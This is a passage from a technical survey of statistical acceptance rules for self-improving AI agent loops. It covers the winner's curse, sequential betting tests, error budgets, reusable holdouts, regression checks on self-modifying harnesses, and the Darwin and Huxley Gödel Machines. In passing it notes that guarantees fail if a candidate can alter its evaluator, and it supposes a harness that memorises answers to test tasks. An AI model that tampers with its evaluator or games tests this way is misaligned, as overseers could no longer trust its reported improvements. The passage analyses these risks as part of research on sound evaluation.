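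Another option is to keep the incumbent's recorded score as the score to beat and never rerun the incumbent. If all candidates are equally good, the tenth has a one in ten chance of having the best score so far, and the hundredth has a one in a hundred chance. Adding up these chances gives about 5 records in 100 candidates, counting the first, which sets a record by default. With only 40 tasks, ties reduce this to about 4.

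That means far fewer false acceptances, but the recorded score becomes misleading. Although every candidate's true rate is 50%, the best of the 100 scores averages about 70% with 40 tasks and would average about 56% with 400. A top score usually reflects some luck as well as skill, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run, an effect known as the winner's curse.

The inflated score also blocks real improvements. A candidate with a true rate of 60% has only a 7% chance of scoring above 70%. Rerunning the incumbent would lower the baseline to a fair level, but candidates equal to the incumbent would again beat it 46% of the time.

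*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how much selection inflates scores in greedy loops. With 16 test items for selection, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, most proposals after the first were harmful, so a typical loop faces worse odds than one with a hundred equal candidates.

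### Betting on disagreements

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares greedy acceptance to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. PACE replaces the comparison of scores with a betting game:

1. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same tasks.
2. The test ignores every task that both solve or both fail, since these don't show which version is better.
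3. The test starts with a wealth of 1. At each disagreement, it bets half its current wealth that the candidate is the one that succeeded. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
4. If the wealth reaches 20, the loop adopts the candidate. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

In symbols, each disagreement updates the wealth $E$ by

$$E \leftarrow E\,(1 + \lambda(2w - 1))$$

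where $\lambda = 0.5$ is the share of wealth at stake, and $w$ is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 if it loses.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each disagreement is at best a fair coin toss. The average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the expected wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability $p$, a player who stops at that moment has an expected wealth of at least $20p$. This can't exceed 1, so $p$ is at most 5%. The bound holds no matter when the player stops, so the loop can check the wealth after every task and stop early. Doing so would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

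Eight straight wins are enough, because $1.5^8$ is 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. With one loss the candidate needs ten wins, and with four losses it needs 15.

PACE's test is much stricter than comparing scores. Suppose the two versions disagree on 8 of 40 tasks and the candidate wins 6 of the 8. Its score is 10 points higher, so a greedy loop adopts it. But if the two versions were equally good, the candidate would still win at least 6 of the 8 about 14% of the time. PACE keeps the incumbent because the test's wealth ends at only 2.8, which is too low to adopt the candidate.

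Betting half the wealth also makes small improvements hard to detect, because the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is better than the incumbent, but its wealth will usually shrink.

### What PACE caught and missed

ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. A separate language model proposed one edit to the system prompt per round. The loop selected edits by their scores on 40 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and 120 other problems served only to check its decisions. An accepted edit counted as a false acceptance if it did not raise accuracy on those 120.

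In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. The other experiment had no such improvement available, and the models' answers varied randomly from run to run.

| Experiment | Model size | Changes per run, greedy | False, greedy | Changes per run, PACE | Accuracy change, greedy | Accuracy change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
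| Real gain available | 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| Real gain available | 3B | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 | +74 |
| No planted gain | 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 | 0 |
| No planted gain | 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 | −1 |
| No planted gain | 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

When a real gain was available, PACE adopted that change and no others. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance, because it stopped as soon as the evidence was clear. The evidence that PACE avoided many pointless changes is stronger than the evidence that it improved accuracy. The two rules tied on the 1.5B model, and the 20-point difference on the 3B model is within the variation between five runs. Greedy acceptance clearly harmed only the smallest model.

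A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well when the real gain was large, so the betting may matter less than demanding strong evidence. When ZayxShawn planted a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them without a false acceptance. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of the changes it accepted were false.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so a hundred useless candidates could still produce five false acceptances on average. The guarantee also assumes that when a candidate is no better than the baseline, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. This assumption may fail if earlier results on the same 40 problems shaped the candidate, and ZayxShawn leaves the effect of this reuse to experiment. The experiments changed only prompts and used one family of models, so they don't show how PACE would work for edits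 to code.

### One error budget for the whole run

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025 and have since revised, limits the risk for the entire run. The designer sets a total error budget $\delta$, say 5%, and the candidate in the $k$-th test gets the share

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$ equals $\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}$, the shares of the first $K$ tests add up to $\delta\left(1 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right)$, which never exceeds $\delta$. The chance that the run ever adopts a useless or harmful candidate is therefore at most 5%, however many it tests. If the measure of quality stays the same throughout, then with at least 95% probability the incumbent's true quality never falls.

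This holds only if the tests are valid and the candidate cannot alter the evaluator or the record of budget used. Failed tests also use up budget, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

The bar rises with every test. With PACE's bets, the first candidate would need 10 straight wins, the second 12 and the tenth 19.

Wu and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds. The candidates were modifications to a numerical integration program that changed how finely it divided an interval. A quick check on eight pairs of results let through at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs. Adding a proper test, either at 5% per candidate or under the shared budget, reduced the observed errors to zero. The program's final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the shared budget needed 8.9 times as many evaluations as the quick check. The extra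 tests gave no benefit when the program had to meet a stricter accuracy requirement, because the quick check alone then made no errors.

In a second simulation, some candidates improved the system, some had no effect and some harmed it. In the table, a candidate with a gain of 0.10 wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent, and one with a gain of 0.25 wins 62.5%.

| Largest available gain | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Real improvements adopted per run | Final quality |
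|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% per candidate | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | 5% for the whole run | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% per candidate | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | 5% for the whole run | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

When gains were small, the shared budget missed three quarters of the improvements that the looser rule found. Both rules missed most of the roughly 18 improvements proposed in each run. The errors that the shared budget prevented were also mild, since nearly all of them involved changes with no effect. At most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful change under the looser rule.

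A better test could recover only part of this loss. By the tenth test, a candidate with a gain of 0.10 had a 4.6% chance of passing. Wu and colleagues calculated that no test with the same error limit and at most 512 comparisons could raise this above 14.6%. They also proved that a run under this kind of budget will eventually stop adopting candidates if every test uses a limited number of such comparisons, though the proof gives no useful estimate of when.

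Their image-classification run shows the winner's curse on a small scale. The second candidate scored 0.43 points higher than its parent on the development images. On 25,000 fresh random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images, only the candidate was right in 401 cases and only the parent was right in 405, and the rule rejected the candidate. Drawing afresh for each test lets the loop reuse the pool many times, but the guarantee then covers only accuracy on that pool, not on new images.

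The revised paper also no longer counts some acceptances from earlier experiments as certified. On CIFAR-10, the average gain was more than two points, but the statistical bounds shown did not rule out a loss.

### Releasing less information from a test set

Testing each candidate on new tasks is safest, but new tasks soon run out. Researchers studied the problem of reusing test sets before language-model agents existed, because data analysts and competition entrants also reuse them.

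*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, shows that reusing a held-out set can make a useless classifier look accurate. The experiment used 10,000 variables of pure noise and random labels, so no method could truly predict the labels more than half the time. A simulated analyst kept 500 variables that seemed related to the labels in both the training set and the held-out set, then combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets but 50% on fresh data. The held-out set had 10,000 cases, so a large test set does not prevent this error.

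*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a rule for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$. If a new entry beats the previous best by more than $\eta$, the leaderboard publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so the entrant learns only that the entry wasn't a clear improvement.

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so there can be only about $1/\eta$ published improvements. The feedback therefore contains little information about the test set, and an entrant can't gradually fit its quirks. After $k$ entries tested on $n$ cases, the leaderboard's error is at most of order

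$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whatever strategy the entrant uses. No method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. An ordinary leaderboard can be wrong by about $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with the number of entries.

Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with an attack that requires no skill. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote. On 4,000 yes-or-no labels, a vote built from 400 random submissions would appear about 57% accurate. The Ladder limited this bias to roughly what chance alone would produce. On 1,785 real entries from a photo competition, it gave nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

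For that test, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own step size. An entry has to beat the best one so far by at least one standard error of the difference between them. This is a fairly weak requirement, since a single comparison of this kind would pass about 15% of entries that are only equally good. Blum and Hardt call their use of it heuristic.

A baseline rule with a margin resembles the Ladder, but most agent loops release far more information than the Ladder does. The Ladder's guarantee no longer applies if the proposer reads its test logs, as it does in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The guarantee is also weaker when an archive has several branches with their own baselines, because these would act much like separate accounts on a leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts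 an entrant holds.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes the reusable holdout, an algorithm that gives the analyst full access to a training set but only filtered access to a held-out set. When the analyst requests a quantity, such as a candidate's accuracy, the algorithm compares its values on the two sets. It returns the training value unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the held-out value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget $B$. Noise in the threshold also hides the influence of any single case. The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out.

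For $m$ questions, error $\tau$ and failure probability $\beta$, the number of held-out cases needed is of order

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\ln\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

The number of questions appears only inside a logarithm, so the analyst can ask very many as long as few of them expose overfitting. In the noise experiment, the method reported the classifier's accuracy to within about 4 points.

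Neither guarantee is practical for a typical agent benchmark. With 100 candidates, a step of 0.05 and a total error of at most 0.1, the Ladder's bound requires about 40,000 test cases for 95% confidence. With the constants in the proof, the reusable holdout would need about 7 million cases for the same error and a budget of five. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their own experiment than the proof allows. But the advice to tell the proposer as little as possible about the selection tasks is useful for a benchmark of any size.

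### How much reuse distorts results in practice

Worst-case bounds assume that someone exploits the test set, deliberately or by bad luck. Ordinary users seem to overfit much less. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reported that competitions on the platform Kaggle frequently revealed significant overfitting to the public test set. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues later compared public scores from 120 of these competitions with scores on private test cases that gave entrants no feedback. They found little overfitting, usually less than one percentage point of accuracy even among the best entries. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test cases and another whose roughly 4,000 cases came from seven people.

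Evidence from image recognition is similar. Hundreds of published results rely on the ImageNet competition's test set of 50,000 images, yet the best models transferred well to newly collected images, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

Tuning a model's settings also does limited damage. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 60% of tuning runs lost nothing by choosing the settings with the best validation score. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately selected settings on the test set. This raised the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by at most 2.8 points on a small language benchmark. The top-ranked model never changed, and for 35 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the increase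 was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

These results don't transfer easily to agent loops. Fregonara and colleagues used 30 random settings per run and chose each without looking at earlier results, whereas an agent's proposer learns from them. Most of the competition test sets also had thousands of cases or more. Hu and Tang's gap of 13 to 20 points came from sets of 16 items, and with 256 items their results were much closer to those from competitions. They also found inflated validation scores in GEPA, so the problem isn't limited to simple greedy loops.

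Stricter acceptance rules may not improve the final system. The rules Hu and Tang tested did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. This is compatible with the PACE experiments, where the main benefit was fewer changes, not higher accuracy.

### What a stricter test costs

Requiring more evidence reduces false acceptances, but the loop will then miss more improvements unless it runs more tasks. The table gives the estimated number of tasks a paired test needs to detect a real gain 80% of the time, if the candidate and the incumbent get different results on a fifth of the tasks.

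| True gain | One test with a 5% error limit | Tenth test under a shared 5% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 tasks | 330 tasks |
| 5 points | 490 | 1,370 |
| 2 points | 3,100 | 8,600 |

In Robeyns and colleagues' coding-agent run, each task cost about two dollars. At that rate, testing for a five-point gain would cost about 1,000 dollars for the candidate alone, a seventh of the cost of their whole run. Strict tests are much easier to run when each case is quick. In Wu and colleagues' image experiment, each round of training took over an hour, while running the models on the 25,000 draws took about half a minute.

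How strict the acceptance rule should be depends on how the loop uses accepted candidates. In an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, a useless candidate becomes one more possible parent, so a lenient rule wastes some computing time but rarely does lasting harm. In a loop with a single incumbent, every later edit builds on a wrongly accepted one. Even an edit with no effect on the score can add to bloat, and a harmful one may make the system fail tasks it used to pass. But a rule that rejects most small improvements can leave the system worse off than one that accepts a few useless changes, as in Wu and colleagues' second simulation.

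The gain from a lenient search can still be measured fairly. Hu and Tang found that testing the starting and final instructions on 64 items the loop had never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so this check would probably expose a false gain of 15 points but could not confirm a real gain of 3.

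## Should a change be rejected if it makes anything worse?

A candidate can beat the incumbent by more than luck explains and still fail tasks that the incumbent used to solve. Anyone who relied on those tasks gets a worse system, even though the average score went up. Some designers therefore reject changes that cause regressions, meaning losses on things that used to work. Others keep even clearly worse versions, because a better one may descend from them. (Worked figures in this part without a named source are the author's own arithmetic.)

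### Fixes that break something else

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a fix does damage elsewhere. The agents in the study write rules for themselves while working through benchmark tasks. For instance, an agent that deleted the wrong file might write a rule to check the path before any destructive action. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, determines whether the rule stays.

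The program reruns up to three sessions with the same kind of failure, and up to two protected sessions, in which something had gone well. It scores each rerun from 0 to 1 on metrics such as task completion and correct use of tools. The rule stays if

$$\Delta_{target}(s_i) \ge 0.05 \text{ for some failed session } s_i, \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_j(s_i) > -0.05 \text{ for every session and metric}$$

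Here $\Delta_j(s_i)$ is the change in metric $j$ from the score the program recorded when session $s_i$ first ran. No gain on the original failure can make up for a loss elsewhere.

In 16 runs, each matched with a run of the same agent without the rule-writing system, these tests accepted 420 rules and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) helped with the failure that had prompted them but damaged something that had worked. The other 172 brought no improvement. A loop that checked only whether a rule helped with the failure that prompted it would have accepted all 211, about a quarter of the 803 rules tested. Some of the damage was large, including a 0.60 drop in task completion.

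The true number of harmful fixes could be higher, because two protected sessions are a tiny sample and the program does not pick them for relevance. If a rule harms one in ten working sessions, a random sample of two will miss the harm 81% of the time.

But chance may also have produced some of the 211. The program picks failed sessions for their low scores and protected ones for their high scores. Agents vary from run to run, so even without a new rule, the failed sessions would tend to score higher on a rerun and the protected ones lower. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often reruns agree, so the size of this effect is unknown.

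The experiment also does not show how much the test improved the agents. Agents with the whole system had higher task-completion scores in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only two. Tayebati and colleagues did not run a version that accepts every rule without testing it, which would have isolated the benefit of the test. The whole system cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

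On Terminal-Bench, where reruns were impractical, the program instead checked the next three sessions for the same failure. If it had no earlier record of how often the failure occurred, it accepted the rule as long as at least one of the three sessions was free of the failure. It rejected no rules in its four runs on that benchmark.

A rise in accepted scores is weaker evidence for strict acceptance rules, because the best score so far can never fall and luck alone would also make it climb. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a legal agent's harness changed only when an audited candidate beat the best score so far. The accepted score climbed steadily from 45.3% to 55.8% on ten hard tasks, while the candidates' scores swung up and down.

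### Small losses that add up

*HarnessX* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which rejects an edit if the agent then fails even one task it had solved before. Taken literally, this rule would block almost every edit. Suppose an agent solves each of 50 tasks on 90% of its attempts. If it runs all 50 again without any edit, it will fail at least one of them 99.5% of the time.

The rule in *HarnessX* allows two attempts per task and counts either success, which cuts these false alarms to about 40%. But the second attempt also hides real damage. If an edit lowers the agent's success rate on a task from 90% to 70% per attempt, the agent still passes 91% of the time with two attempts.

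In one run, five edits of the same type passed this check in a row, but performance fell by 14.0% after the sixth. No single edit had broken the rule. *HarnessX* attributes the drop to harmful interactions that built up while each was too small to detect.

Tayebati and colleagues saw a milder decline in an agent that used GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. Between the first and last quarters of the run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the agent's advantage over its unmodified twin fell from 0.017 to −0.016. Every rule had passed its own test. The rules may have competed for the model's attention or given conflicting advice, but the data cannot show which.

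This was the only clear decline among the five runs with such data. Another model on the same benchmark went from 10 rules to 47 and stayed ahead throughout.

The system had a second check for this problem, which reran all the recorded cases with every active rule in place. It missed the decline partly because it flagged only drops of at least 0.05 on a single case, while the loss was smaller and spread over many tasks. It also covered only sessions the system had recorded after a confirmed failure. And if a crowded rulebook caused the harm, rerunning an old session might not recreate the conditions in which the agent searched for its rules.

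Comparing a new version with an older one can catch losses that these step-by-step checks miss. If ten edits each lower the score by one percentage point and the acceptance rule tolerates losses of up to two, every edit passes when compared with the version before it, but the last version is ten points worse than the first. A direct comparison of those two versions would probably reveal the loss. The survey *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) also derives conditions under which accumulated regressions stay bounded.

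### How large a gain pays for a loss

Forbidding every loss is impractical when results are noisy, so a designer may instead ask how much gain makes up for a given loss. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) answers this for the average reward over all the tasks users bring.

Let $Z$ be the incumbent's failure rate. Let $L$ be the candidate's average gain on failed tasks multiplied by $Z$, which expresses the gain as a change in the overall score. Let $D$ be the average size of the change on retained tasks, those that the incumbent solved, counting gains and losses alike. If $J$ is the average reward, then

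$$J(c) - J(b) \ge L - (1-Z)D$$

for a candidate $c$ and an incumbent $b$. If the designer allows a change of at most $\delta$ on retained tasks, the candidate is certain to be better overall when

$$L > (1-Z)\delta$$

With a failure rate of 30% and an allowed change of 0.04, the gain $L$ must exceed $0.7 \times 0.04 = 0.028$. In a thousand pass-or-fail tasks, the incumbent solves 700 and fails 300. The candidate might lose 28 of the 700, so it has to fix more than 28 of the 300. Its success rate on the failed tasks must therefore rise by more than 9.3 percentage points. (When an agent solves a task on only some runs, the task counts partly as failed and partly as retained.)

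The condition is cautious because it treats every change on retained tasks as a possible loss. A candidate that does slightly better on those tasks must meet the same requirement as one that does slightly worse. But the condition protects only the average, so all 28 lost tasks could belong to the same user.

A real loop has only estimates of these quantities. The acceptance rule that Cai and colleagues propose requires an estimated gain of at least $\tau$ and an estimated change of at most $\delta$, where

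$$\tau - \varepsilon_L - (1 - \hat Z + \varepsilon_Z)(\delta + \varepsilon_D) > 0$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is the largest error expected in one of the estimates, and $\hat Z$ is the estimated failure rate. If the gain could be off by 0.01 and the other two quantities by 0.02 each, the required gain rises from 0.028 to $0.01 + 0.72 \times 0.06$, or about 0.053.

If the errors stay within these limits, every adopted candidate is a real improvement, and the guaranteed gains add up from one adoption to the next. This requires measuring the new incumbent again after each adoption, and it assumes that users keep bringing the same mix of tasks.

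### Why the rule stops accepting improvements

As an agent gets better, it has fewer failures left to fix and more successes that an edit could damage. Eventually the required gain is larger than any gain still available. Cai and colleagues show that their rule can accept further improvements only while

$$J(b) < 1 - (1-Z)\delta - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ combines the measurement errors. For pass-or-fail tasks with $\delta = 0.04$ and perfect measurement, the ceiling is a success rate of about 96.2%. If the combined error is 0.05, it falls to 91.3%.

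Better evidence about losses can raise this ceiling. Cai and colleagues' second rule uses the candidate's measured losses instead of the allowed change, and no longer counts improvements on retained tasks as possible damage. Suppose an agent fails 2% of its tasks, and a candidate fixes half of those failures without breaking anything. The first rule requires a gain above $0.98 \times 0.04$, or about 0.039, but the largest possible gain is 0.02. The second rule compares the actual gain of 0.01 with a measured loss of zero, so the candidate passes if the allowance for measurement error is below 0.01.

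Errors that small require a lot of testing. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed failure rate $Z$, the number of test runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to $1/u$, where $u$ is the remaining gap to a perfect average reward. In the procedure they analyse, the number of tasks and the number of runs per task each grow roughly as $1/u^2$. The minimum they prove is only $Z/(10u)$ runs, which is 3 for a failure rate of 30% and a gap of 0.01, so it shows how the number of runs grows but is of little use for planning a test.

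In their experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, three ways of generating edits produced 288 proposals. The cautious acceptance rule, which used 48 validation tasks in each of four settings, adopted only two.

Cai and colleagues then retested the proposals on other tasks. Depending on how the edits were generated, 26% to 39% appeared to meet the target of a gain of at least 0.05 and a change of at most 0.50 on retained tasks. That target is very loose. By the condition above, it guarantees an overall improvement only if the agent fails more than 90% of its tasks, so rejecting many of these proposals may have lost nothing. But further runs confirmed that one rejected proposal raised the overall score on the retest tasks by at least 0.056. The rule's estimate of its gain on failed tasks was 0.146, but the lower confidence limit was 0.038, just short of the 0.05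 target.

### Worse versions that lead to better ones

A strict rule also throws away candidates that are worse now but would have led to something better. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such candidates in its archive, provided they can still edit code. It picks parents at random, with probability proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that agent $i$ solves, and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scorers and the second favours agents that have had few chances. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent.

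In 80 iterations, Zhang and colleagues raised the score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0% and on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but selection on those tasks probably inflated that score.

Much of the improvement carried over to other settings. When Zhang and colleagues ran the harness evolved on SWE-bench with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting harness. It also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a benchmark it had not evolved on. The SWE-bench search took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

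To see which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues changed them one at a time:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The variant in the last row replaces the current version with any new one that can still edit code, even a much worse one. Its poor result shows that lax acceptance is dangerous when the loop keeps no earlier version to fall back on, so it isn't evidence against strict rules.

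The second row is a fairer test of leniency, since that loop builds only on its best version. It finished 10.3 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck in the full system's run is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But Zhang and colleagues give only one result for each alternative.

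Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored below their own parents. A rule that required each child to beat its parent would have rejected both. This does not prove that the rule would have led to a worse result, since the search might have found another route to an equally good agent. The two versions may also have been as good as their parents and scored lower by chance.

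### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine tolerates low scorers, but it still prefers parents with high scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a benchmark score is a poor guide to which agent will produce good descendants. They judge a parent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity is

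$$CMP(a) = E\left[U\left(\underset{a' \in C(a)}{\arg\max}\ Score(a')\right)\right]$$

Here $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ when the search ends, $Score$ is the rule for choosing a final agent, and $U$ is that agent's true performance. $E$ averages over the ways the search could go. An agent with a modest score can therefore have a high value if its descendants are likely to include a strong agent.

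Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts only rewrites that it can prove useful. According to one theorem, a system with access to every agent's true clade-metaproductivity could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use none of a known budget and that every modification uses one unit of it.

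In this setting, the machine repeatedly chooses between a parent and its newest child, and it can't return to agents outside the chosen one's clade. The final agent must come from that clade, so the clade's value equals the expected result of the choice. It is therefore optimal to pick the higher value each time and keep the parent in a tie.

No real system knows these values, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates them by pooling test results:

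$$\widehat{CMP}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by all agents in the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by all agents in the clade}}$$

Suppose an agent solved 4 of 10 tasks and its two children solved 16 of 30 between them. Pooling these results gives the agent an estimate of 20 out of 40, or 0.50. Another agent solved 6 of 10, but its child solved only 3 of 20, so its estimate is 0.30. The first agent is the better parent by this measure, despite its lower individual score. For an agent without children, the estimate uses only its own results.

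To choose a parent, the system draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around that agent's estimate and takes the highest draw. Agents with few results have wider distributions, so they are sometimes chosen. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system tests one agent on one task at a time, favouring agents that have done well so far, and creates new agents slowly as results accumulate. After 800 tests it would have about 55 agents.

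Wang and colleagues checked how well different measures predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. The agent's own benchmark score had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 in the trees built by the two earlier systems. The pooled estimate reached 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, even with the branch containing the best descendant left out. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the pooled estimate's correlation on SWE-bench is 0.51, only slightly above the 0.44 for the better of the earlier systems.

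The three systems then started from the same agent, with up to 800 tests each:

| | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only about two tasks on each benchmark. The time saving is much clearer, though some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

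A larger search used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the new agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting version and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a human-designed harness using the same model.

An archive also lets the proposer find faults in an agent by comparing its attempts with those of others, so an agent that never has children can still be worth keeping. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, Liu and colleagues kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents but gave the proposer more evidence. The proposer may see the same agent's attempts at two tasks, or attempts at one task by agents from different lines, instead of one failed attempt. With 200 tests per run, this raised the final score from 73.3% to 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and from 77.9% to 93.2% on the Polyglot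 subset. Without the comparisons between lines, the Polyglot score was 74.6%.

### Different rules for breeding and for use

A loop can avoid much of the conflict between strictness and leniency by using one rule to decide which versions to keep for breeding and another to decide which version people will use. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, for example, picks parents by the results of their whole clade but picks the final agent by that agent's own results.

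The final choice also accounts for uncertainty by comparing agents at a set percentile of their plausible success rates. Suppose one agent has solved 9 of 10 tasks and another 80 of 100. At the 5th percentile, their success rates are about 64% and 73%, so the second agent is chosen even though it solved a smaller share of its tasks.

The separation works best when the search happens away from users, where a weak version can't harm anyone's work. A version under test still runs code and writes its successors, so it needs the same sandbox and limits on access as a version in use. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, by contrast, a new rule takes effect during its trial, in the same sessions where the agent does its work. There is more reason to be strict from the start with a system like that.

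Testing only the finalist against the incumbent also takes far fewer tasks than running a long series of tests under a shared error budget. The comparison covers all the edits made since the incumbent, so it can catch small losses that have added up. If it finds damage, engineers can test the finalist's archived ancestors to see where the damage began.

The tests before adoption should also cover tasks that the search did not optimize for. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evolved a harness on Polyglot and raised its score there by 27 points, so the harness would have passed a check limited to Polyglot. But when Liu and colleagues ran it on SWE-bench Pro, it solved 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 16.7% for the starting harness.

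*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists regressions on rare but important tasks among the unsolved problems of self-improving harnesses. It recommends running separate regression tests, releasing changes to a few users first and keeping a way to restore the old version. Designers have to include the rare tasks in those tests deliberately, because a random sample can easily miss them. If one request in 200 is critical, a random set of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no critical requests.

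## Can a baseline rule and a complexity limit together guarantee improvement?

A baseline rule with a margin screens out lucky candidates, and a complexity limit leaves less room for fitting the quirks of the test cases. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, combine them into one acceptance rule and prove that, with high probability, every change it adopts in a whole run is a real improvement. The proof needs a measure of how much the loop could ever learn to fit. (Worked figures in this part without a named source are the author's own arithmetic.)

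### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that a family of predictors can label in every possible way.

Predictors that answer yes to every number above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single number either way, depending on the threshold, but with two numbers, such as 3 and 7, no threshold gives yes for the smaller and no for the larger. Predictors that answer yes inside an interval have a VC dimension of 2, because they can label two numbers in all four ways but can't accept the outer two of three numbers and reject the middle one. Predictors that answer yes wherever a polynomial of degree up to $k$ is positive have a VC dimension of $k+1$.

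When agents are graded pass or fail, the grades take the place of the labels. Suppose a loop can write harnesses that store the answers to any 100 tasks they would otherwise fail. By choosing which answers to store, the loop can produce every pattern of passes and failures on those tasks, so the VC dimension of the harnesses it can write is at least 100.

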